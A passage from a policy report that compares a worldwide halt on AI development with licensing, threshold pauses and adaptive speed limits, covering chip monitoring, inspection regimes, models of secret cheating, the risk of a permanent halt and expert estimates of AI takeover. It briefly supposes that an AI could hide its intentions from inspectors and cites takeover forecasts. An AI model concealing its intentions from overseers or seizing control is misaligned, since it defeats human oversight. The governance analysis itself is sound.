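Governments can enforce limits on training only if they know where the chips are. The draft would require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a facility that its government had declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect companies, universities and government agencies but very few individuals. A cluster of that size could reach the draft's reporting level of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they are and let inspectors in, while owners of small clusters might have to move theirs to a larger site and use them remotely.

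Small clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and those above 1,000 within ten days. They allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, although the draft requires states to register every covered cluster within 120 days. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 2025 prices, those chips would be worth roughly $3 billion to $31 billion.

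Inspectors would also check what the chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs. If they could not rule out prohibited work, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, even if it took place in a third country. The technical body could examine the code and data, which might include trade secrets or medical records, though the draft has rules against copying them. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and the council could cap the factories' output.

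The research restrictions would intrude most on individuals. States would have to stop prohibited research within their borders, and the draft also bans funding, teaching or publishing it. Officials would interview people who used to work in restricted fields, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could plausibly track the 5,000 company researchers, but millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

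The research ban also keeps the chip rules from extending to ordinary computers. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection. Governments would then have to consider monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

If the council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country. If a country kept violating the agreement, others could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its covered chips and its advanced chip-making equipment.

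Scher and colleagues don't estimate the total cost of enforcement, or give figures for inspectors, intelligence work or compensation to chip owners. But even a very large budget would be small compared with the value of a substantial reduction in risk. At $10 million per life, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion to Americans alone, which is more than inspections at $100 billion a year would cost over three centuries. The political drawbacks are therefore a more serious objection than the budget.

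### The institute's own comparison

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published six months before the draft, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a halt with three other ways the world might respond to advanced AI. They rated each for four dangers, including "lock-in", their term for a lasting harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
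|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project that races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher list three drawbacks of their preferred halt: it would be hard to implement, it would delay AI's benefits, and it is not a complete strategy. They leave open how development should resume afterwards. Their ratings of the four scenarios are their own judgements, and none of the scenarios is a strict graded regime. The comparison therefore supports a halt over a race or light regulation, but not over strict licensing or a large slowdown.

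### Why verification gets harder during a pause

Gan models two countries that pause together, either of which could secretly resume. Neither country's AI improves during the pause, but both keep acquiring chips, so the country that is behind could catch up faster if it resumed later. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors would therefore have less time to find a secret programme before it overtook the other country.

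In Gan's example, each country values mutual restraint at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If inspectors find a secret programme in time, the other country resumes development and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

If inspectors detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* per month, the probability that they find it within the catch-up time of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). For a 32% chance of detection, *mw* must be at least 0.383. Monitoring takes 27*m* from the 1.5 each country gains by cooperating, and neither will accept a net loss, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The catch-up time must then be at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months, and it falls below that after month 18.9. The monitoring required uses up 57% of each country's gain at the start of the pause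 and all of it by month 18.9.

The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
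| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It cannot start |

Gan chose the values of cooperation and cheating for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The underlying problem is more general and also affects graded plans that include a long pause. The AI Futures Project, for example, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040.

The draft agreement could slow this process because it bans research into better chips and lets the council limit how many chips factories make. If a country's research capacity stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop shrinking. But existing services would also get fewer new chips, so one drawback of a lasting agreement would be less growth in the AI use that a halt is supposed to preserve. Cheaper monitoring would also help. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to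 develop.

Deterring cheating is also easier than preventing it. With a 32% chance of detection, a secret programme still has a 68% chance of success. Cutting that chance to 5% would take about 4.5 times as much monitoring as either country in Gan's example would pay for. The remaining risk is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

A government that shared that belief would have much less reason to cheat. With Gan's other figures unchanged, a government is no longer tempted to advance secretly if it thinks doing so carries more than a 34% risk of catastrophe. But great danger can also weaken the response to cheating. When Gan uses the takeoff scenario's own risks, including 80% for a race, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than resume development after discovering a violation. Its threat to resume becomes believable only after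 6.1 months of safety research. The draft agreement relies on sabotage and military force instead of a renewed race, which avoids this problem but risks war.

### Surveillance, power and conflict

The draft would concentrate power in the way Carlsmith fears. The United States and China could amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. Other countries could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them.

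Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because perhaps one to ten people could control a superintelligence. Yet Barnett and Scher rated lock-in as medium under both a halt and light regulation. The reply is more convincing against a national race for dominance, where they rated lock-in as high. It also leaves out a graded regime in which public authorities supervise the companies.

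On surveillance, Scher and colleagues point out that governments already inspect dangerous industries closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. To prevent abuse, Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international control. Nuclear inspections are a good precedent for monitoring data centres, but a much weaker one for tracking the careers of people who know how to train AI. The closest example they give of such tracking is an international centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, and it relied on jobs rather than penalties.

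Military computing is harder to inspect. The draft allows lighter inspections of sensitive sites, since armed forces and intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to take part. A rival would most expect to find a secret project at these sites. The whole council must consent to every inspection of a suspected site, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum, and on each country's spies and satellites to detect projects that inspections miss. They thought large secret AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025, but warned that governments might build them later.

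Uncovering a secret project through spying could itself lead to conflict. States would agree in advance not to treat a justified strike on a data centre as aggression. Scher and colleagues say that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, all against Iran's nuclear programme. A strike on China or the United States over disputed evidence would be far more dangerous because, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a halt as low, which seems plausible only if the major powers comply.

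### What graded regimes would need

A domestic licensing system would not need foreign inspectors or air strikes, but it would need certified assessors and an agreed way to measure danger, which are still lacking. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of OpenAI's proposals, suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private assessment industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

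The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models, would need enough staff and tools to test every frontier model before its release. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could release its model if the agency missed its deadline, and the agency could not block the release even if it finished on time. Amodei's plan would let the government block a model but would require the same expertise. The staffing and cost of both systems still have to be worked out.

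Writing the rules could take longer than the time available. To change a binding rule, an American agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite comments and give its reasons. Khan notes that officials had still not settled which cyberattacks companies must report four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting them. By comparison, the entire takeoff period Gan describes lasts 18 months. Khan also warns that Congress might cancel state AI laws before a federal replacement is working, which would leave less oversight than before.

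Both kinds of regime would also face legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could license frontier models. They think courts would probably accept a licensing system even if AI models count as constitutionally protected speech. A scheme to classify AI research would be much harder to defend, because courts presume it unconstitutional for the government to forbid publication in advance. The government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

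The need to ban research is a bigger obstacle for a halt than for licensing, because a licensing agency can control training and releases while leaving research free. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen discovers it. They acknowledge that no court has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from revealing how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case.

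### How much a threshold pause would save

Advocates of a halt argue that a serious threshold pause would need nearly the same means of enforcement. Barnett and Scher call the ability to stop AI development on demand an "Off Switch", which includes the legal powers, monitoring and international arrangements needed to stop dangerous work everywhere. They want governments to build it now, even if those governments disagree about when to use it.

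A government that promises to stop at a threshold has to build most of this machinery in advance. Scher and colleagues' schedule allows two years to find the smaller chip clusters, longer than Gan's whole takeoff period. Waiting may also make enforcement harder. Inspectors can detect the training of a new model fairly easily, but they have much more difficulty checking that people are not using an existing one for prohibited research. That check matters more as models become better researchers.

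The table compares what each policy would need.

| Machinery | Domestic licensing | Worldwide threshold pause | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and monitoring chips | At licensed companies | Worldwide, before the trigger | Worldwide, from the start |
| Tests of how dangerous models are | Essential | Essential | Mainly for mid-sized models |
| Restrictions on research | Not needed | Ready for use after the trigger | From the start |
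| Foreign inspections and penalties | Not needed | Needed | Needed |

The advocates' claim is therefore mostly right about a worldwide threshold pause and wrong about domestic licensing. Critics of a halt can point out that a domestic rule takes little to enforce, but they cannot also credit it with the risk reduction of a worldwide pause. A threshold pause would still avoid much of the burden of a halt, because researchers would remain free and people would keep getting better AI until a model reached the threshold. If none ever did, governments would never have to use the most intrusive powers.

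A halt and a serious threshold pause need some of the same enforcement machinery, which also lowers the break-even probability. In the earlier invented example, a halt loses 10% of the value of a good outcome and a graded regime loses 2%. If monitoring for a serious threshold pause raises the second figure to 4%, the gap falls from eight percentage points to six. With the same risk reductions as before, the break-even probability falls from about 23% to 17%.

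### Whether a ban is easier to check

A training limit set in FLOP gives inspectors a definite number to check, whereas a licensing decision depends on estimates that experts disagree about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by capability if anyone could predict it in advance. But they argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague wording, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

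That treaty let both countries keep testing below the cap, so it is as much a precedent for a graded limit as for a ban. A cap on research compute or a fixed waiting period also avoids most judgements about danger. Both are harder to check than a ban on large training runs, because inspectors have to separate capability research from safety work or find out which model researchers are using.

A full halt would also require officials to make difficult judgements about which research materially advances AI towards superintelligence, which training methods to approve and which medical or industrial projects to exempt. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change some of these boundaries, as well as the FLOP limits, for 30 days. The training ban would be easier to check than a licence based on a safety case, but the research ban might be just as open to dispute as such a licence.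 Fewer exemptions would make the halt easier to enforce, but would sacrifice more of the medical and scientific progress that the draft is meant to protect.

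## Extinction and a permanent halt as irreversible errors

Even a halt that every country obeyed would be a mistake if safe superintelligence was possible and nobody ever lifted the ban. Extinction would also be permanent, so supporters and opponents of a halt accuse each other of risking something irreversible.

### The value of keeping a choice open

When one choice is irreversible and better evidence is on its way, keeping the other choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. Suppose, with invented figures, that launching superintelligence today has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. A good outcome is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a world that never builds superintelligence 0.3. An immediate launch is then worth 0.6 on average. If people could wait ten years and find out for certain whether a launch would be safe, they would launch only in the safe case.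 Allowing for a 5% loss of value from the delay, waiting is worth

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.69.

Waiting is better here only because people can act on what they learn. If they learned nothing in the ten years and launched anyway, they would get 0.57, which is worse than launching at once. If they learned that a launch was safe but could not lift the ban, they would get 0.3.

Advocates of a halt think this reasoning favours them, because governments could restart development after a mistaken halt, but nobody would be left to choose differently after an extinction. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Carlsmith writes that when opponents of restraint admit that survival might require it, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in the scenarios where it does.

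Critics reply that a halt might never end, whereas a government with a graded regime can tighten it if the evidence gets worse.

### Why a halt might never end

Matthew Barnett's 2023 post describes how governments could impose an indefinite ban by writing it into law, repeatedly extending a temporary ban, or setting licensing standards so strict that hardly anyone meets them. Barnett compares the last route to American nuclear power, where building new plants stayed legal but capacity has barely grown since 1990. A graded regime such as licensing can therefore also end in a permanent ban.

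Barnett expects a pause on AI to be extended by default. Many people fear that an AI could hide its intentions from close inspection, so developers might be unable to prove a system safe within decades, let alone six months. Restarting would also look more dangerous as the pause went on, because unused computing power would build up. People who feared for their jobs or liked things as they were would defend the pause too.

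Bostrom has a similar worry. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his paper on timing, one danger of a pause is that it could become permanent, and the benefits of superintelligence would be lost.

People with good reasons to wait might postpone a launch more than once. In Bostrom's main example, with the more realistic death rates used earlier, people alive today do best by waiting about 15 years. By then many of them will have died and others will have been born, so the population will again be fairly young and gain from waiting longer. By this report's calculation, each new delay is shorter than the last, and together they add up to about 20 years. A permanent halt would therefore need some other cause, such as political inertia or a safety standard that nobody can meet.

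More recently, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, attributed AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment. Investment depends on momentum, which wolajacy thinks would be hard to regain. Investors took fright in November at the much smaller crisis over Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. A pause would therefore probably bring an "AI winter", a long collapse in funding, and leave only the slow fall in the price of computing to drive progress.

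This is a better argument for a long delay than for a permanent one. Barnett notes that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate it would fall a thousandfold in 20 to 30 years, and AI would become cheap to develop even if investors stayed away. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered both times. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would slow such a recovery because it bans research into better chips. Lost momentum is a problem for graded regimes too, since AI shares fell in September after company leaders merely asked for slower development.

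### Why it might end anyway

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had rejected this kind of worry three weeks before wolajacy's post, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long, and compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She suspects that her opponents trust today's society to act much more than they trust later ones.

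Grace also argues that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding stopping too much. She calls the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulation. She adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down by accident, which she counts as over-regulation.

Her point that for ever is a long time has some force. If governments had a 5% chance of lifting a halt each year, the chance that it was still in force would be about 8% after 50 years and under 1% after 100. With a 1% chance each year, those figures would be 61% and 37%. But the yearly chances are not independent, because if nobody can prove an AI safe this year, the same problem may well keep the halt in place next year.

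### Halts that ended and halts that did not

Earlier technologies give some evidence about how often halts end. Most of these examples are Barnett's.

| Halt | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Experiments combining DNA from different organisms, 1974 | Scientists resumed them from 1975 under containment rules |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Tests resumed in 1961, then a 1963 treaty banned them |
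| Nuclear power in Germany after the Fukushima accident, 2011 | A three-month stop became part of a phase-out, and the last reactors closed in 2023 |
| Nuclear power in Japan after the same accident | Operators have been restarting some reactors since 2015 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | The government lifted the pause in 2017 and ordered a new one in 2025 |
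| Human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes | Many countries still ban them |

Work restarted when people badly wanted the benefits and regulators had safety rules they could apply. Both were true of the DNA experiments, which led to the modern biotechnology industry. Bans lasted longer when people had a substitute or a moral objection that safety evidence could not resolve. For example, the nuclear powers could still test weapons underground after the 1963 test ban.

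Advanced AI would be in enormous demand and has no close substitute, which supports Grace. But it also has no accepted safety test, and many people object to it for other reasons, which supports Barnett. Nuclear power is the most difficult case for Grace, because people never forgot how useful it was. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the argument that over-regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths through air pollution.

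These are a few selected cases, and most were limited to one country or one kind of work. When one country bans a technology, others can keep using it and show that it is safe or profitable. A worldwide halt on AI would remove that source of pressure and evidence, so it could last longer than a national ban.

Barnett himself doubts that a worldwide halt could last more than a few decades without something like a global police state. He notes that governments cannot even get rid of tax havens, and that a country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban than by being a tax haven. A halt with weaker enforcement would be less likely to last forever, but its end could be more dangerous, because it might come when a secret or hurried project succeeded.

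### How likely permanence would have to be

Let *q* be the probability that a halt never ends. If an endless halt means losing the good long future that safe superintelligence could bring, the halt gives a better chance of that future only if

(1 − *q*)(1 − risk after the halt) > 1 − risk under the graded regime.

The risk after the halt includes whatever might go wrong when development resumes. If that risk is 3% and the graded regime's is 8%, *q* must be below 0.05/0.97, or about 5%. With risks of 10% and 40%, *q* must be below 0.30/0.90, or a third.

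The table gives the highest *q* at which a halt is still better. In this report's earlier calculations, the risk was 8% under Gan's cheapest "learn, then replay" policy and 25% under the same policy when a less careful rival was racing. It was about 40% with a 15% cap on research compute and at least 60% with a 60- to 90-day waiting period.

| Risk under the graded regime | 3% risk after the halt | 10% risk after the halt | 20% risk after the halt |
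|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | halt is worse | halt is worse |
| 25% | 23% | 17% | 6% |
| 40% | 38% | 33% | 25% |
| 60% | 59% | 56% | 50% |

In 2023, Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end date. This is the chance of a long halt, which he did not assume would be permanent, so it is not a value of *q*.

The formula can also be used to check Grace's claim about over-regulation. Suppose *q* is 5%. If the risk is 10% with a halt and 40% with a graded regime, the halt gains 30 percentage points of safety and loses 4.5 points to the chance of permanence. Under-regulation is then the much larger danger, though the danger of over-regulation is not minuscule. If the risks are 3% and 8%, the gain and the loss are almost equal. Her claim is therefore most convincing when the available graded regimes are weak.

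Two changes to the assumptions make a halt look better. If humanity could still have a future worth 0.3 without superintelligence, as in the first example, one limit on *q* would rise from 5% to about 7%, and the other from a third to a half. Graded regimes can also become permanent bans, as Barnett's nuclear example suggests. If the regime with the 8% risk had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban, the limit on *q* for the halt would rise from 5% to about 10%.

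How long a halt must last to count as permanent depends on whose lives matter. If only people alive today matter, a century-long halt is almost as bad as an endless one, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. The same halt would hardly matter to someone who gives every future generation equal weight. Bostrom argued two decades ago that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk to humanity's future by one percentage point.

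Barnett objects that Bostrom's argument assumes a long delay would leave later civilisation just as valuable. He fears that the surveillance needed to maintain a halt would leave institutions and culture damaged even after the halt ended, and points out that East Germany's political culture still differs from West Germany's decades after reunification. If the risk were 3% with a halt and 8% without one, damage that made the later future only about 5% less valuable would cancel the halt's advantage, even if the halt was certain to end.

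### Planning the restart

Advocates can reduce *q* by deciding in advance how a halt would end. Lifland and Irving, for example, both plan to resume if rivals keep racing. Neither pause is likely to become permanent just because no one ends it, but both could end during a race, when restarting is especially dangerous.

Other plans accept or even seek a permanent halt. Alexander favours a global pause, during which people might study alignment, enhance human intelligence, or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Anyone who supports fortifying the pause cannot also reassure critics that it will be temporary.

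Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. He thinks green-lighting is harder to arrange between countries. International assessors might need to see a country's algorithms and other secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, and sharing those could help everyone build more dangerous AI. If governments agree on a halt without deciding how to approve further steps, they may have to work that out in a hurry when the halt starts to weaken.

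A treaty that expired after a fixed period unless governments renewed it would be less likely to become a permanent ban by accident, but a single country could end the halt by refusing to renew, whether or not AI had become any safer. If the treaty instead lasted until governments agreed to lift it, a single country could prolong the halt by withholding agreement, even after AI had become safer. Analysts therefore have to estimate the risk after the halt together with the chance that it never ends, and do so for a particular treaty.

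### Whether governments could tighten a weaker regime

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy of keeping options open. They think transformative AI could arrive within ten years but that its risks and benefits are deeply uncertain. They therefore want governments to avoid over-regulating now while building the expertise, legal powers and access to information needed to act later. Because the stakes are so high, they would spend almost unlimited public money on this preparation, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it.

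They are wary of early restrictions partly because regulations are "sticky", or hard to change once people have organised around them. Their example of a bad early rule is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They oppose a treaty banning frontier development and think it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

Weak rules are also hard to replace, because companies that have built data centres, taken on debt and hired staff under a permissive law will resist a stricter one. Governments also lose some options while they prepare. For example, they cannot make researchers forget a published method. To keep the option of stopping, governments would have to start tracking chips now, which is harder to do without burdening companies than hiring experts or requiring reports.

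The power to tighten a rule is also useful only if small accidents come before large ones, which advocates of a halt doubt.

### What economic models of learning recommend

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast to adopt a new technology that speeds growth in many industries but might cause a disaster. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that the technology is safe. If a disaster occurs, some industries may be unable to return to the old technology. The best policy in the model is to adopt the new technology slowly at first and faster as confidence grows. If the possible damage rises in proportion to the gains, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly. Firms adopt the technology too fast because they do not bear all the damage.

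Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous falls from 50% to about 26%. But if the danger appears only in much more capable systems, as advocates of a halt believe, disaster-free years with today's AI are almost no evidence about it, and the probability should stay close to 50%.

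*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by waiting and by doing, which here means scaling the technology up. In the model, an AI firm can raise its technology level but never lower it. The technology is either good or bad, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows which. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it gains disproportionately if the technology is good or suffers less than society if it is bad.

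The regulator could use taxes, fixed caps or more complicated rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology level at each date. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in control, and revises the answer as evidence arrives. For example, it might allow a larger step after a year of use reveals no harm, but it can leave the cap where it is if it finds a serious problem.

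They prove that no other policy has a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences the model allows. The regulator does not need to know why a firm is going slower than the limit. The firm may have found a problem or be waiting for news before taking a step it cannot reverse. Since society has more reason for caution than the firm does, it also benefits when the firm slows down.

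They also show that, when there are finitely many technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Regulators would therefore not have to bind themselves in advance to keep it. That makes it more credible than a promise to stop at some future threshold, which companies may expect governments to break.

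Koh and Sanguanmoo's results support adaptive rules over fixed ones, but they do not settle the dispute over a full halt because they leave open where the limit should be. A halt is a limit set at today's level, and a sufficiently pessimistic regulator would choose it and keep it until the evidence improved. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that their results hold when a bad technology can become good over time, for instance through safety research, even if its harms are harder to fix at higher levels. The chance of such improvement gives the regulator another reason to wait.

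Their model also assumes away Barnett's main worry. The firm cannot undo an increase in capability, but the regulator can always raise the cap, so *q* is zero. The model has no rival country, so nobody moves ahead while the firm waits. A real government would need to be able to enforce its speed limit on others and be willing to relax it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and have taught people a lot. That record is evidence that learning by doing paid off between 2023 and 2026, but not that the next step is safe.

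### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

The same disagreement arises in law and policy over which precautionary standard to apply. Winter and Bullock distinguish several versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The strictest version bans any risky activity until its supporters prove it harmless. Nobody can prove this for transformative AI, so the ban would halt development for the foreseeable future. Winter and Bullock reject this version because it ignores the harm regulation can do.

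The European Union uses a milder version, which weighs the costs of regulating against the costs of not regulating. This is much closer to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A code of practice for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act invokes this version.

Some scholars defend a stronger form of precaution for catastrophic dangers, treating extinction as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that restricting AI in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states kept developing it. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case its benefits could be just as "infinite" as its risks.

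Policies also can't be compared by expected value if losses are infinite, because a 3% chance of an infinite loss is as bad as an 8% chance. A more workable rule is to choose the policy with the lowest total probability of permanent catastrophe, including catastrophes that AI might have prevented. If an endless halt counts as a permanent catastrophe, this rule gives the same condition on *q* as before. If only extinction counts, it selects whichever policy makes extinction least likely, however much people lose in other ways.

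The effect of uncertainty depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so uncertainty delays approval. If a regulator had to show that the benefits of restricting an AI system exceeded the costs, uncertainty would let development continue. Licensing by safety case puts the burden on the developer, so it is precautionary even though it is a graded regime.

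## How the answer changes with the probability of catastrophe

In the break-even formula, *p* is the probability of catastrophe if nobody restrains AI development. Published estimates range from almost zero to nearly 100%, and most of them are for a slightly different probability than *p*.

### Who gives which number

The largest set of estimates comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace led in 2023. Different groups answered three versions of the question. The first group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. The second group estimated the chance of this happening within the next 100 years, and their median was 5% and their mean 14.4%. The third group considered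 only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%, although the first group's question already included these catastrophes, so they cannot be more likely than the outcome that group estimated.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts that a panel of experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid.

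Several researchers at or near the leading companies gave higher numbers that autumn. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10% (McGreevy, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, 2026). Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that the chance that everyone dies is about 50%. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 10% chance of an AI takeover within one year. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he put the chance of a takeover within three years at nearly 50% if AI companies do not take proactive steps.

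At the top of the range, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates of 99.99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% for Elon Musk and 10% to 25% for Amodei. It also quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, who thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

| Who and when | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
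|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No time limit | Median 5%, mean 16% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving, October 2026 | AI kills everyone | No time limit | About 50% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years, if companies fail to act | Near 50% |
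| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Loss of control | Full-speed takeoff | 75%, as an example |
| Yudkowsky | Existential catastrophe | No time limit | Above 95% |

### Why the numbers do not line up

The estimated probability of catastrophe depends heavily on how the event is defined. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the median was 5% even with rapid progress. Headlines can hide such differences. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk within five years, but a "catastrophe" could be a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights.

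Takeover and extinction are also different events. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that literal human extinction would be about 25% likely if AI did take over. On that guess, a 50% chance of takeover implies about a 12% chance of extinction from takeover. The formula requires the probability of takeover, while Bostrom's life expectancy calculations require the probability of extinction.

Estimates of the risk also depend on the period they cover. A 10% risk per decade, if it stayed constant until 2100, would add up to about 54%. Nobody expects it to stay constant, but Hubinger's "over 10%" and Irving's 50% may not be far apart if they cover different periods.

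The hardest difference to correct for is what the forecaster expects governments to do. An ordinary forecast already allows for some chance of regulation, whereas *p* in the formula assumes there is none. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 25% and expects a 50% chance that governments will adopt a regime that removes 60% of the danger. The risk without regulation is then 25% / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 36%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI made the assumption explicit, putting the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

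Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard that used nearly the same question as the researchers' survey, with the word "unimpeded" added. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, but people who attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most. The same selection affects specialists. At a February 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among AI researchers in general, selection can instead lower the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely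 to learn about them.

### Different probabilities in the formula

The next table uses the earlier invented figures for a halt, which removes 95% of the risk and loses 10% of the value of a good outcome. A graded regime loses 2% of that value and removes 30%, 60% or 80% of the risk. Each entry is the expected value of the halt minus that of the graded regime, in percentage points of the value of a good outcome, so a positive number favours the halt.

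| *p* | Graded regime removes 30% | Removes 60% | Removes 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.8 | −6.3 | −7.3 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −4.5 | −6.5 |
| 25% | +8.3 | +0.8 | −4.3 |
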